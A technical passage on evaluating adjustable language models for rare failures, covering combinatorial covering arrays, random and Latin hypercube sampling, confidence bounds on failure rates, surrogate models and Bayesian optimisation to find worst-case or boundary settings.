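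A language model has far fewer settings than Linux, so an evaluator is unlikely to run out of memory when building a covering array. But constraints between settings still matter. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none". An evaluator who builds the array without this rule and then deletes the invalid combinations may also delete the only test of some valid pair of settings.

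A fault's order also depends on which options the tester counts. When Medeiros and colleagues included the options that decide whether a file is compiled at all, the share of faults that depended on a single option fell from 40% to 17%. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (Krieter, Thüm and colleagues, 2022) gives an example adapted from BusyBox. The fault occurs when debugging is on and a block-size option is off, but the faulty code is included only if file transfer is on and either downloading or uploading is on too, so the order is four rather than two. A pairwise array of seven configurations included one with debugging on and block size off, but file transfer was off in that one, so the fault never appeared.

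An evaluator of a language model could make the same mistake. Suppose a steering vector and a system prompt together cause a problem, but only at high reasoning effort. If the evaluator leaves reasoning effort out of the array and runs every test at low effort, the tests will miss the problem whatever the value of t.

### Testing all 26,256 configurations of JHipster

A list of known faults omits any that nobody has found yet. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a developer's choice of database, login method and other components. They first excluded some choices, such as the commercial Oracle database, which left 26,256 configurations. Two people spent four months building the test system, and 80 machines then ran it over four nights.

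Of these configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. The researchers traced all but 242 of the failures to six faults and attributed the rest to their own testing tools and network. Five of the faults involved two options each, and the sixth involved four.

A pairwise array of 41 configurations found five of the six faults. An array of 126 configurations, or 0.5% of the total, covered all triples and found all six. Covering all triples did not guarantee finding the fault that involved four options, and Halin and colleagues describe that discovery as a "collateral" effect. It was still very likely, because the fault affected 1,468 configurations, or 5.6% of the total, and even 126 configurations picked at random would almost certainly have included one of them.

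The fault that was hardest to find by random sampling involved only two options, the MongoDB database and logging in through a social network. It affected 128 configurations, and a random sample of 126 would miss it 54% of the time. Covering arrays are most useful for failures like this one, which depend on few options but occur in a small share of configurations. Their overall advantage was moderate, since random samples of 126 found an average of 5.3 of the six faults and random samples of 41 found 4.5.

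JHipster's developers tested the same 12 configurations every time they changed the code, and these revealed none of the six faults. Twelve random configurations would have revealed 2.7 on average. The developers had probably already fixed anything that broke in their usual 12, so passing those tests was poor evidence that other configurations worked. The same could happen with a language model if its developer keeps testing and correcting it at the default setting.

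### Smaller arrays and partial coverage

Each configuration takes time to test, so researchers have tried to make arrays as small as possible. Serra and colleagues explain that, for on-off settings tested in pairs, finding the smallest array is easy when every combination is allowed but NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

Many cases can still be solved in practice. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) studied 47 configurable systems in *How Low Can We Go?* and found smaller pairwise arrays than earlier methods in 85% of cases. For 63% of the systems, they proved that no smaller array exists. To do this, they looked for a set of combinations, no two of which can appear in the same valid configuration. If there are 30 such combinations, every covering array needs at least 30 configurations, so an array of 30 is the smallest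 possible.

An evaluator who already has test results can measure how many combinations they cover. NIST gives the example of a spacecraft with 82 variables. Its test set covered every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, although it was not a covering array. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 test sets across eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of combinations covered is a valid predictor of how many faults a test set will find. This supports using the measure for conventional software, but doesn't show that it would work for language models.

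### A grid for the four-dial assistant

To apply a covering array to the four-dial assistant, the evaluator has to choose a list of positions for each numerical dial. Take five evenly spaced ones:

- w at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1;
- α at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2;
- T at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

With 20 system prompts, the grid has 5 × 5 × 5 × 20 = 2,500 settings. If we count w = 0.5, which is on the edge of the failing band, as inside it, exactly one of these settings exceeds the tolerance: w = 0.5, α = 2, T = 1 and the dangerous prompt.

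An array that covers all pairs needs at least 100 settings, because each of the 20 prompts has to occur with each of the five positions of a numerical dial. A simple recipe shows that 100 is enough. Number the positions of each numerical dial from 0 to 4 and the prompts from 0 to 19. For every prompt p and every i from 0 to 4, test the setting with

w at position i, α at position i + p, T at position i + 2p

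where positions start again at 0 after 4. Each prompt then occurs with every position of every numerical dial. For any two numerical dials, the difference between their positions is p or 2p. As p varies, this difference takes every possible value, so all 25 combinations of positions occur.

Covering all triples takes at least 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 settings, and 500 is again enough. For each prompt p, the evaluator can test all 25 combinations of w and α and set the position of T to p plus the positions of w and α, again starting over at 0 after 4.

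The failing combination involves all four dials, so neither array is certain to contain it. If the evaluator numbers the positions and prompts at random, every combination is equally likely to be in the array, so the chance of including the failing one is 100/2,500 = 4% for the pairwise array and 500/2,500 = 20% for the array of triples.

These chances are still better than those of an evaluator who changes one dial at a time from the default and so never reaches the failing combination. On this grid, that evaluator would test 32 settings and cover only 99 of the 375 pairs of positions.

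NIST says that testing all combinations of four to six parameters gives very strong assurance. For a product with only four dials, though, covering all four-way combinations means testing the whole grid. Covering arrays reduce the number of tests most when a system has many more dials than any one failure involves. If the assistant had a fifth dial with five positions, such as reasoning effort, the grid would grow to 12,500 settings, but an evaluator could still cover all pairs with 100 settings by putting the new dial at position i + 3p.

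If the failing band of w moves from 0.4–0.5 to 0.55–0.65 and everything else stays the same, the failing region is as large as before but lies between the grid positions 0.5 and 0.75. The assistant fails on 1% of requests at all 2,500 grid settings, so an evaluator who tests every one will find nothing wrong. Testing only the grid assumes that w = 0.5 is representative of nearby values such as 0.55 and 0.6. Kuhn and his co-authors warned about this assumption about classes of values, and it is false here.

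A finer grid, with steps of 0.1 in w, would help because it would include 0.6. But the minimum array size would rise to 220 settings for pairs and 1,100 for triples, and the evaluator could not know whether 0.1 was fine enough. An alternative that needs fewer settings is to divide each numerical dial into five equal intervals and draw a new random position within an interval each time it appears in the array. The chance of hitting the failing region is then about 1.25% with 100 settings and 6% with 500, wherever the band of w lies. Settings drawn entirely at random would do about as well, so the array gives hardly any advantage against a failure of higher order than its strength.

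### How language models differ from configurable software

Real dials can also violate the assumption about classes. In one of the steering experiments, the rate of harmful responses changed sharply between neighbouring strengths.

Random outputs are a bigger change. When Libpng has the wrong combination of options, it fails to compile every time, so one test is enough. The four-dial assistant responds acceptably to 80% of requests even at its worst setting. If an evaluator sends one request at each of the 500 settings in the array of triples, the ordinary failure rate of 1% will produce about five unacceptable responses, and the failing setting, if it is in the array, will add only 0.2 on average. With 100 requests per setting, the failing setting will be easy to spot because it will produce about 20 failures, compared with about one at each of the others, but the test will require 50,000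 responses.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with a similar problem for individual prompts. It looks for features that might predict which prompts that pass a few runs will fail in later ones. If that works, evaluators could concentrate repeated runs on the prompts most likely to fail.

With a fixed tolerance, settings can also jointly cause a failure without interacting. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests by default, and turning up any of three dials adds two percentage points, regardless of the other dials. Any two dials together give a failure rate of 5%, which is within a tolerance of 5%, but all three give 7%. The model could therefore pass a pairwise test and still exceed the tolerance when all three dials are turned up. With a tolerance of 4%, two dials would be enough, so the order of the failure, meaning the number of settings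 needed to cause it, depends on the tolerance ε. An evaluator could detect this case by fitting a statistical model to the measured failure rates and using it to predict the rates for untested combinations.

Errors in automatic grading can look like interactions between settings. If a grader misreads tables, for example, and the assistant writes tables only with one particular prompt at high reasoning effort, the array will show an apparent failure of order two. Before reporting an interaction, the evaluator should have people read some of the responses.

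The method works for system prompts only if there is a finite list of them. A template works well because each slot can be treated as a dial. For the earlier template with slots for tone, product name and date, 4,380 of the 21,900 texts are enough to cover every pair of slot values. If a slot accepts free text, the evaluator has to choose some examples and hope they are representative.

Conversations also conflict with the condition about sequences of events. If programmers can change settings between turns, a covering array of fixed settings doesn't test the order of the changes.

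### Combinatorial tests of language models

So far, researchers have mostly used combinatorial methods to choose prompts and inputs. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024) come closest to the problem of a model with several adjustable settings in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*. Their example is a system that summarises computer code, with choices about the prompt, the comments supplied with the code, and generation settings such as temperature. There are about 200,000 possible combinations, but 12 are enough to include every pair of options at least once. They suggest that people grade about 30 summaries for each combination, at roughly five minutes each. Grading would take about 30 hours for the 12 combinations and 500,000 hours for all of them.

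Ackerman and colleagues aim to find a good combination rather than rule out bad ones. They justify their small design by the general principle in experimental statistics that low-order effects usually dominate, but they do not test whether this holds for language models. *TestifAI* (2026) likewise describes low-order failures as an assumption of combinatorial testing. There is reason to expect at least some interactions, because *TCARD* (2026), which uses a designed experiment to screen prompt components, notes that one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

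Other work tests the effect of order. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rearranged the answer options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Four options have 24 possible orders, but the study used six, chosen so that any three options appear in every possible order relative to one another. In several cases, at least half of the rearranged versions got a different answer than the original question did. This kind of design, called a sequence covering array, could help evaluators test changes of settings during a conversation.

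SBA Research's *KomMKonLLM* project in Vienna is developing open-source software for combinatorial tests of whether language models respond consistently. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which applies combinatorial testing inside neural networks by generating inputs until they cover many combinations of neuron activity. DeepCT doesn't cover the settings that a deployer chooses.

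The most informative test of the analogy is *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which covers four open models that answer questions about images. The researchers degraded the image and the question at the same time, using five kinds of image damage, such as blur, and five kinds of text damage, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They tested all 400 joint conditions on each of 1,500 questions. They always took the model's most likely next token, so sampling added no randomness.

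In one example, a model correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained some misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made together. For the two Qwen models, between 26% and 29% of the questions that passed under each kind of damage alone failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests of these questions failed, so the average failure rate gave little indication of how many questions were vulnerable.

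Wan and Wang then tried pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests, treating the kind and strength of image damage and of text damage as four separate factors. On average, these arrays found only 51% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, depending on the model. Random choices found 40% to 46%, and testing the strongest damage first found 61% to 68%. The arrays did relatively poorly because many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors. For the Qwen models, 11% to 14% of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of maximum damage still failed under another combination.

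The result also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If the 20 damaged images are the values of one factor and the 20 damaged questions are the values of another, every joint failure has order two. A pairwise array would find all of these failures, but it would contain all 400 conditions.

Random variation and grading errors don't explain these failures away. When Wan and Wang repeated tests on the Qwen models, about 90% of the failed tests failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests failed. They also reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and confirmed 57 as genuine joint failures. However, the models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiment varied inputs instead of settings. It shows that pairwise coverage can miss many failures in a language model, but not how often failures from steering, blending, temperature and system prompts involve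 three or more settings.

Nobody has yet established the interaction rule for language models. That would require a study like the one on JHipster, in which researchers test every setting on a grid and identify the smallest combination of dial positions that causes each failure. Such a study is feasible for a product with few dials. Sending 200 requests at each of the four-dial assistant's 2,500 grid settings would produce 500,000 responses, less than a fifth of the 2.6 million that Wan and Wang graded. One study would not establish the rule for other models, but several with similar results would give evaluators some basis for choosing t.

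## Drawing settings at random to estimate how much of the range fails

A covering array is certain to find a failure only if the failure involves few enough dials. If an evaluator instead draws settings independently at random from the whole range, the results can be used to estimate the share of settings that fail, however many dials the failures involve and whatever the shape of the failing region. However, *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (Pett, Thüm and colleagues, 2024) points out that random sampling doesn't guarantee that the tests cover the combinations an engineer considers critical.

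### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share s of the range exceeds the tolerance. Each draw misses the failing settings with probability 1 − s, so N independent draws all miss them with probability

(1 − s)^N

If 1% of settings fail, 100 draws miss them all 37% of the time, and 300 draws miss them 5% of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound when every tested setting passes. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any s that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − s)^N = 0.05 gives

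s = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact numbers: 29 clean trials bound a rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. If one setting fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and with two it is about 6.3/N.

Drug regulators apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups of patients. For the four-dial assistant, 1,000 draws with no failures give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of the whole range that fails. But only about 50 of those draws use any given system prompt, so the upper bound for one prompt is about 6%.

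Clean results provide weaker evidence as failures get rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well 520 clean responses distinguish a harm rate p from half that rate. When p is 1%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. When p is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. No number of clean draws puts an upper bound on the worst failure rate W, but one confirmed failing setting proves that W exceeds the tolerance.

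### Finding the failing region of the four-dial assistant

The assistant's failing region covers one setting in 8,000. An evaluator needs to draw about 24,000 settings at random for a 95% chance that at least one falls inside the region, where the number of draws N is found by solving (1 − 1/8,000)^N = 0.05.

Noticing the failure takes more work, because the assistant still responds acceptably to 80% of requests in that region. If the evaluator sends one request per setting, the chance that a draw lands in the region and produces a bad response is 0.2/8,000, or one in 40,000. A 95% chance of seeing at least one such response takes about 120,000 draws, and it would be hard to pick out among roughly 1,200 ordinary failures.

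Testing in two stages works better. The evaluator sends ten requests at each setting, then another 100 if at least two of the ten fail. About 0.4% of settings with the ordinary 1% failure rate go to the second stage, compared with 62% of settings in the failing region. Because the first stage misses the other 38%, the evaluator needs about 38,400 settings for a 95% chance of detecting the region. That takes 384,000 responses in the first stage and about 16,000 in the second.

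Imperfect detection also weakens the 3/N bound. If a test detects a failing setting with probability d, a clean result bounds the failing share at about 3/(dN). The value of d depends on how far the setting exceeds the tolerance. A test that flags a setting when at least two of ten requests fail will catch a setting with a 6% failure rate only 12% of the time, so the bound on the share of such settings is about 25/N.

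### Spreading the settings more evenly

Independent draws give every part of the range the same chance of being sampled, but any one sample is uneven. If an evaluator divides the range into 100 equal cells and draws 100 settings, about 37 cells will contain no setting. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (2013) describes the same weakness, in which random samples leave wide gaps and place some points almost on top of each other.

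A Latin hypercube sample spreads the sampled positions of each dial evenly across its range. For N settings, the evaluator cuts each numerical dial into N equal intervals, draws one position from each interval, shuffles each dial's list separately and combines the lists entry by entry into N settings. With N = 100, the sample for the assistant has exactly 10 settings with w between 0.4 and 0.5, and 20 with T above 0.8. The evaluator can also use each of the 20 prompts five times.

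A Latin hypercube can still cover combinations of dials unevenly. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) shows one whose points cluster along a diagonal on two of its dials, leaving much of the range empty. One remedy is to build the sample on an orthogonal array, a covering array in which every combination occurs equally often. With four dials, nine settings can then include each pairing of low, middle and high positions exactly once for any two dials.

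Low-discrepancy sequences, the best-known of which is the Sobol sequence, spread points evenly over several dials at once. To measure discrepancy, we take every box that starts at the lowest position of all the dials and compare its share of the points with its share of the range. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two. If we halve each of three numerical dials, the range splits into eight boxes, and each successive block of eight Sobol points should have one point in every box. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) defines this property for any number of dials.

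An evaluator can extend a Sobol sequence if the first results are unclear, but must choose the size of a Latin hypercube in advance. *On optimal experimental designs for Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2017) calls this the Latin hypercube's main difficulty. However, *SF-SFD* (2023) warns that low-discrepancy sequences, such as Sobol sequences, can perform much worse when the sample is very small or its size is not a preferred number, such as a power of two.

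None of this helps much with the assistant's failing region. A Latin hypercube of 100 settings puts an average of 100/8,000 settings inside it, the same as independent draws. A Sobol sequence can do slightly better. For three dials, its first 2,048 points include two in every box that fills 1/1,024 of the range and is made by repeatedly halving the dials' ranges. The failing region contains such a box, so running the sequence once for each prompt, or 40,960 settings in total, is certain to reach it. The same number of independent draws would reach it 99.4% of the time.

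Even spreading is more useful for estimating the average failure rate A and for fitting a model to the results. But the settings are no longer independent, so the 3/N bound doesn't strictly apply. An evaluator who wants that bound should use ordinary random draws.

### Uniform draws or draws from use

Uniform draws estimate how much of the range fails, but that share depends on where the range ends. Suppose the developer lets α go down to −4 instead of −2, and the new settings fail only at the ordinary rate. The failing share drops from one in 8,000 to one in 12,000, although the product is no safer for anyone who was already using it.

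Drawing settings from usage logs estimates how often users encounter a failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, note that software testers typically want uniform coverage, while AI developers want to cover the way people will use the system. If a deployer whose settings make the assistant fail accounts for 1% of all requests, drawing settings in proportion to requests gives a 95% chance of reaching the failing region within 300 draws, instead of the 24,000 needed with uniform draws. Draws from the logs can't reach that region if no deployer has chosen settings in it.

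The evaluator also has to decide whether to draw requests or deployers. Drawing requests is right for estimating total harm, because each deployer then counts in proportion to the number of requests it handles. To estimate how likely a typical deployer's product is to fail, the evaluator would draw deployers instead.

OpenAI has tested how well logged use predicts failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, cut them off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the categories of disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts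 chosen because they had caused trouble before.

Across 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. One category was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the test environment differed from the real product.

Recent conversations predicted rates better than old ones, to within a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the categories most connected to agents, which people rarely used when volunteers contributed those chats. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They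 suggest that the newest logs may therefore predict best, although changes to system prompts during the same period could explain part of the variation.

These experiments sampled conversations rather than settings. Logs of settings could go out of date even faster, because one decision by a developer, such as Anthropic's change to the default effort level, can switch many customers to a new setting at once.

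Rare failures are hard to find in logs too. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000, which is the 3/N rule again. Developers may also want to know how likely users are to meet a kind of failure that testing has never shown. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of conversations. If 2,000 conversations include six such types, the estimate is 0.3%. Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing.

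One sample can serve both purposes. The evaluator draws half the settings uniformly and half from use, then reweights the results. If u(λ) is the uniform probability of a setting and q(λ) its share of use, the mixed sample draws it with probability p(λ) = ½u(λ) + ½q(λ). The average failure rate in use is then estimated by

Â = (1/N) Σ yᵢ q(λᵢ)/p(λᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if response i is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. No weight can exceed 2, so a few unusual settings can't dominate the estimate. If use changes later, the evaluator can put the new q into the formula without repeating the tests, as long as p stays the same and the requests themselves haven't changed.

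### More settings or more requests per setting

With a fixed budget of B responses, the evaluator can test many settings with a few requests each or a few settings with many. Let V_between be the variance of the true failure rate R(λ) across settings, and V_within the average variance of a single response at a given setting. With m new requests at each setting, the variance of the estimated average is

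(m V_between + V_within)/B

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for dividing responses among prompts. As with repeated responses to one request, the variance is smallest at m = 1, so using a new setting for every request gives the best estimate of the average.

Suppose half the settings never fail and the other half fail 10% of the time. V_between is then 0.0025 and V_within is 0.045. With 10,000 responses, the standard error of the average failure rate is 0.22 percentage points at m = 1 and 0.54 points at m = 100. For the four-dial assistant, the choice of m hardly affects the standard error, because nearly all its settings have the same failure rate.

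New settings may cost extra, though. Changing the temperature is free, but making and loading a new blend takes time. If a new setting costs as much as c requests, the best number of requests per setting is

m = √(c V_within / V_between)

When c is 50 in the example above, m is 30.

Finding which settings fail, rather than estimating how much of the range does, requires repeated requests at the same setting, even when trying a new one takes no extra effort. In the two-stage test of the assistant, for example, the first ten requests identified the suspicious settings.

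A pilot can also show which groups of settings need more requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes Neyman allocation, which divides a budget among questions in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. Applied to system prompts, it would give a prompt with a 20% failure rate about four times as many requests as one with a 1% rate.

The pilot should also vary the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety score, while the judges' temperature and the wording of their instructions contributed very little. Testing more settings can't remove the error that comes from using a single judge. In another of Messing's tests, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording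 contained the true value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

Messing found that sending every question three times on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a pilot. Some repetition can still help when it shows that responses vary little. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between repeated runs to narrow confidence intervals on a coding benchmark. With 1,100 responses per model, the intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

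### Predicting settings that nobody tested

An evaluator can fit a statistical model to the sampled settings and use it to predict R everywhere else. The simplest choice is a regression with a term for each dial and a term for each pair of dials:

logit R(λ) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ + Σ βⱼₖxⱼxₖ

where the x's describe the setting and the logit, log(R/(1 − R)), keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Each system prompt after the first needs its own coefficient, and so does its interaction with each numerical dial. The assistant's model therefore has 83 coefficients. This model can represent two dials that make each other worse, but it can't represent a failure that needs all four.

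A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption, which is that nearby settings have similar failure rates. It gives the rates at two settings a correlation that falls with distance, such as

ρ(λ, λ′) = exp(−Σ θⱼ(λⱼ − λ′ⱼ)²)

where θⱼ controls how quickly the correlation fades as dial j moves. Suppose failure rates across the range have a mean μ of 1% and a standard deviation τ of 2 percentage points, and that one tested setting has a rate y of 5%. Ignoring sampling error, the prediction at another setting is μ + ρ(y − μ), with a standard deviation of τ√(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.8, the prediction is 4.2% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 6.6%, so the evaluator still can't tell whether that setting is within the 5% tolerance.

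With many tested settings, the process combines them as

R̂(λ) = μ + k(λ)ᵀ(K + ηI)⁻¹(y − μ)

Here K holds the correlations between tested settings, k(λ) holds their correlations with the new setting, y lists the measured rates and η allows for random error in them. Deng and colleagues explain that, for a suitably smooth function measured without error, the bound on the largest prediction error shrinks as the largest distance from any point to its nearest tested point shrinks. Evenly spread samples help by reducing that distance, although no single design was best on all the functions Deng and colleagues tried.

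System prompts are a problem for this method because there is no natural measure of the distance between them. *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that Gaussian processes handle continuous options well but struggle with categorical ones. Random forests, which average many decision trees, can handle both. The evaluator could also fit a separate Gaussian process for each prompt, but each would have only a twentieth of the data.

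### How well the predictions work

Engineers have long used fitted models to predict the speed of configurable software. *Predicting Performance of Software Configurations* (2019) gives the example of VP9, a video encoder, where measurements of 250 configurations can be used to predict all 216,000. The study compared several learning and sampling methods and found that no combination was the most accurate for every program.

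Some programs' running times change in steps as their settings vary. In *ConfigCrusher* (2019), every configuration of the compression program Kanzi took about 4 or 61 seconds. A smooth curve fitted to those measurements would predict times in between that never occur. *Dividable Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) deals with uneven data by splitting the measurements into groups and training a separate network on each, but it can form groups only from configurations that somebody has measured.

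*TestifAI* comes closer to the problem of adjustable AI models. It tested four image models and one language model on inputs with several kinds of damage at once. The language model judged whether two questions meant the same thing, and the changes to its inputs included typing errors and synonyms. Each kind of damage could be absent or at one of five levels, so three kinds gave 216 combinations. The paper measured the 91 combinations with at most two kinds of damage and trained a random forest to predict results for the other 125.

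If the effects were independent, multiplying them would be enough. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its accuracy under three separate changes would keep about 50% under all three. The random forest can also learn when two changes interact. Its aggregate error on combinations of three or four changes was less than 7%, and it reduced the number of model runs by about 60% to 80%. The predictions were less accurate when the researchers chose the same number of tests at random from all combinations.

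These results are encouraging for estimating average accuracy, but the predictions are too imprecise for a 5% tolerance. In the part of the range where all three changes were strong, the average prediction was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points. The experiment also varied the inputs to classifiers, not the settings of a model that writes text. The researchers acknowledge that their method may go wrong when three or more changes interact in ways that tests of pairs don't reveal, and they recommend testing some larger combinations too.

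### Why fitted models miss narrow regions

This approach would fail on the four-dial assistant. On the earlier grid of 2,500 settings, with a default at w = 0 and a safe prompt, the assistant fails on 1% of requests at all 308 settings that differ from the default on at most two dials. Any sensible model fitted to those results will predict a 1% failure rate everywhere. Its average error over the grid will be less than 0.01 percentage points, but it will be wrong by 19 points at the failing setting.

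Using a Gaussian process would also understate the uncertainty. If every measured rate is close to 1%, the estimate of τ will be close to zero, and the intervals will be narrow even far from any test. Those intervals are valid only if the failure rate varies similarly in the tested and untested parts of the range.

Checking the predictions against new random settings is unlikely to expose the mistake. A check with 1,000 settings has only a 12% chance of including one from the failing region, so the model will probably pass with an excellent score.

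Random draws are more likely to help find the failing region if the failure rate rises gradually towards it. If the rate were noticeably raised over an interval twice as wide on each of the three numerical dials, the affected part of the range would be eight times as large, and about 3,000 random settings would give a 95% chance of landing in it at least once. A model fitted to the results could then help locate the worst settings, provided that the evaluator sent enough requests at each sampled setting to measure the rise.

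## Searching for the worst setting

In a search, the evaluator tries to find the setting λ with the highest failure rate R(λ), and so the worst case W. The evaluator uses each result to choose the next setting instead of drawing it at random.

R has no formula, so the evaluator has to estimate it by sending requests and grading the responses. If k of n requests fail, the measured rate k/n has a standard error of √(R(1 − R)/n). Suppose 2% of requests fail at one setting and 3% at a neighbouring one. The evaluator needs about 1,950 requests at each setting for that difference to equal twice its standard error.

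Noisy measurements make a search much slower. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012) proved in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* that without noise, the gap between the settings a search tries and the true maximum can shrink almost exponentially, if the function is regular enough near its peak. With noise, the known rate was roughly 1/√t after t measurements, so halving the gap takes four times as many measurements.

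### Climbing from several starting points

The simplest method is a hill climb. The evaluator picks a random setting, measures its neighbours, moves to the one that fails most often and repeats until no neighbour is worse. This finds a local maximum, which may be far below W, so the evaluator starts again from other random settings and keeps the worst result. If 10% of starting points lead to the true maximum, 29 climbs give a 95% chance of reaching it.

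The performance of blended models can have many local optima. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization*, measured accuracy along the straight path from a small language model, T5-base, to versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. They reported "numerous alternative local minima" but did not count them. In the earlier straight-line blends of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of instructions followed had one peak at w = 0.3 and a higher one at w = 0.5. A search that started at w = 0.2 and moved up in steps of 0.1 until the share fell would have stopped at the lower peak.

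### Bayesian optimisation

A hill climb uses only the latest measurements. Bayesian optimisation uses all of them, usually through a Gaussian process. The procedure is:

1. Measure a few settings, often chosen at random.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, which gives every untested setting a predicted rate μ(λ) and a standard deviation σ(λ).
3. Measure the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(λ) + √β σ(λ), where β controls how much uncertainty counts.
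4. Add the result, refit and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues explained in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) why the rule adds the two terms. An evaluator who always measures the setting with the highest prediction tends to get stuck in a shallow local optimum, while one who always measures the most uncertain setting learns about the whole range, including parts that are almost certainly harmless.

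They also proved that the average gap shrinks towards zero, but the proof depends on R being as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. It also uses a large β. For a grid of 2,500 settings and 95% confidence, their formula sets √β at about 4.8 for the first measurement and 6.4 for the hundredth.

The guarantees get much worse with weaker assumptions. Srinivas and colleagues cite a bound that assumes only a limit on how fast the function changes. Under that bound, halving the average gap with three numerical dials takes 32 times as many measurements.

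Bayesian optimisation can work quickly. Lee and colleagues used it to choose six blend coefficients, each between 0 and 1. In one run, after ten random blends, it took nine guided ones to come within 0.59 percentage points of the best accuracy found in 60 evaluations. An evaluator can use the same procedure to look for the worst blend instead of the best, but the search may take longer, because good blends filled a broad part of their range and a failing region may be narrow.

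System prompts have no natural measure of distance between them, so the evaluator can run a separate search for each approved prompt. For the four-dial assistant, this takes up to 20 times as much testing.

### Mapping the edge of the failing region

A developer who wants to cap a dial needs to know where the failure rate crosses the tolerance ε, which may be far from the worst setting. Finding that boundary is called level-set estimation. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) points out that this is a different objective from finding the maximum, so it needs a different rule for choosing measurements.

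A common choice is the straddle rule, which measures the setting with the highest value of

1.96σ(λ) − |μ(λ) − ε|

The value is positive when the 95% interval for the setting's failure rate includes ε, so that the evaluator can't yet say which side it is on. Here are three settings with a tolerance of 5% and √β = 2, in percentage points:

| Setting | Predicted rate | Standard deviation | Upper confidence bound | Straddle value |
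|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | −0.02 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.92 |
| C | 9.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | −2.04 |

An evaluator looking for the worst case would measure C next, while one mapping the boundary would measure B, because C almost certainly fails already. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed 1.96 with a number drawn at random each round, so the evaluator doesn't have to adjust it for the number of rounds or candidate settings.

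Both rules have trouble with abrupt boundaries. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain that a smooth Gaussian process blurs a sudden jump and so misplaces the boundary. If R jumps from 1% to 20%, no setting has a rate of exactly 5%, so the curve the evaluator is trying to trace does not exist. Betti and colleagues instead trained a classifier to label each setting as above or below the threshold, then chose new settings spread along the estimated boundary. On their engineering simulations with sudden jumps, this generally located the boundary with fewer measurements.

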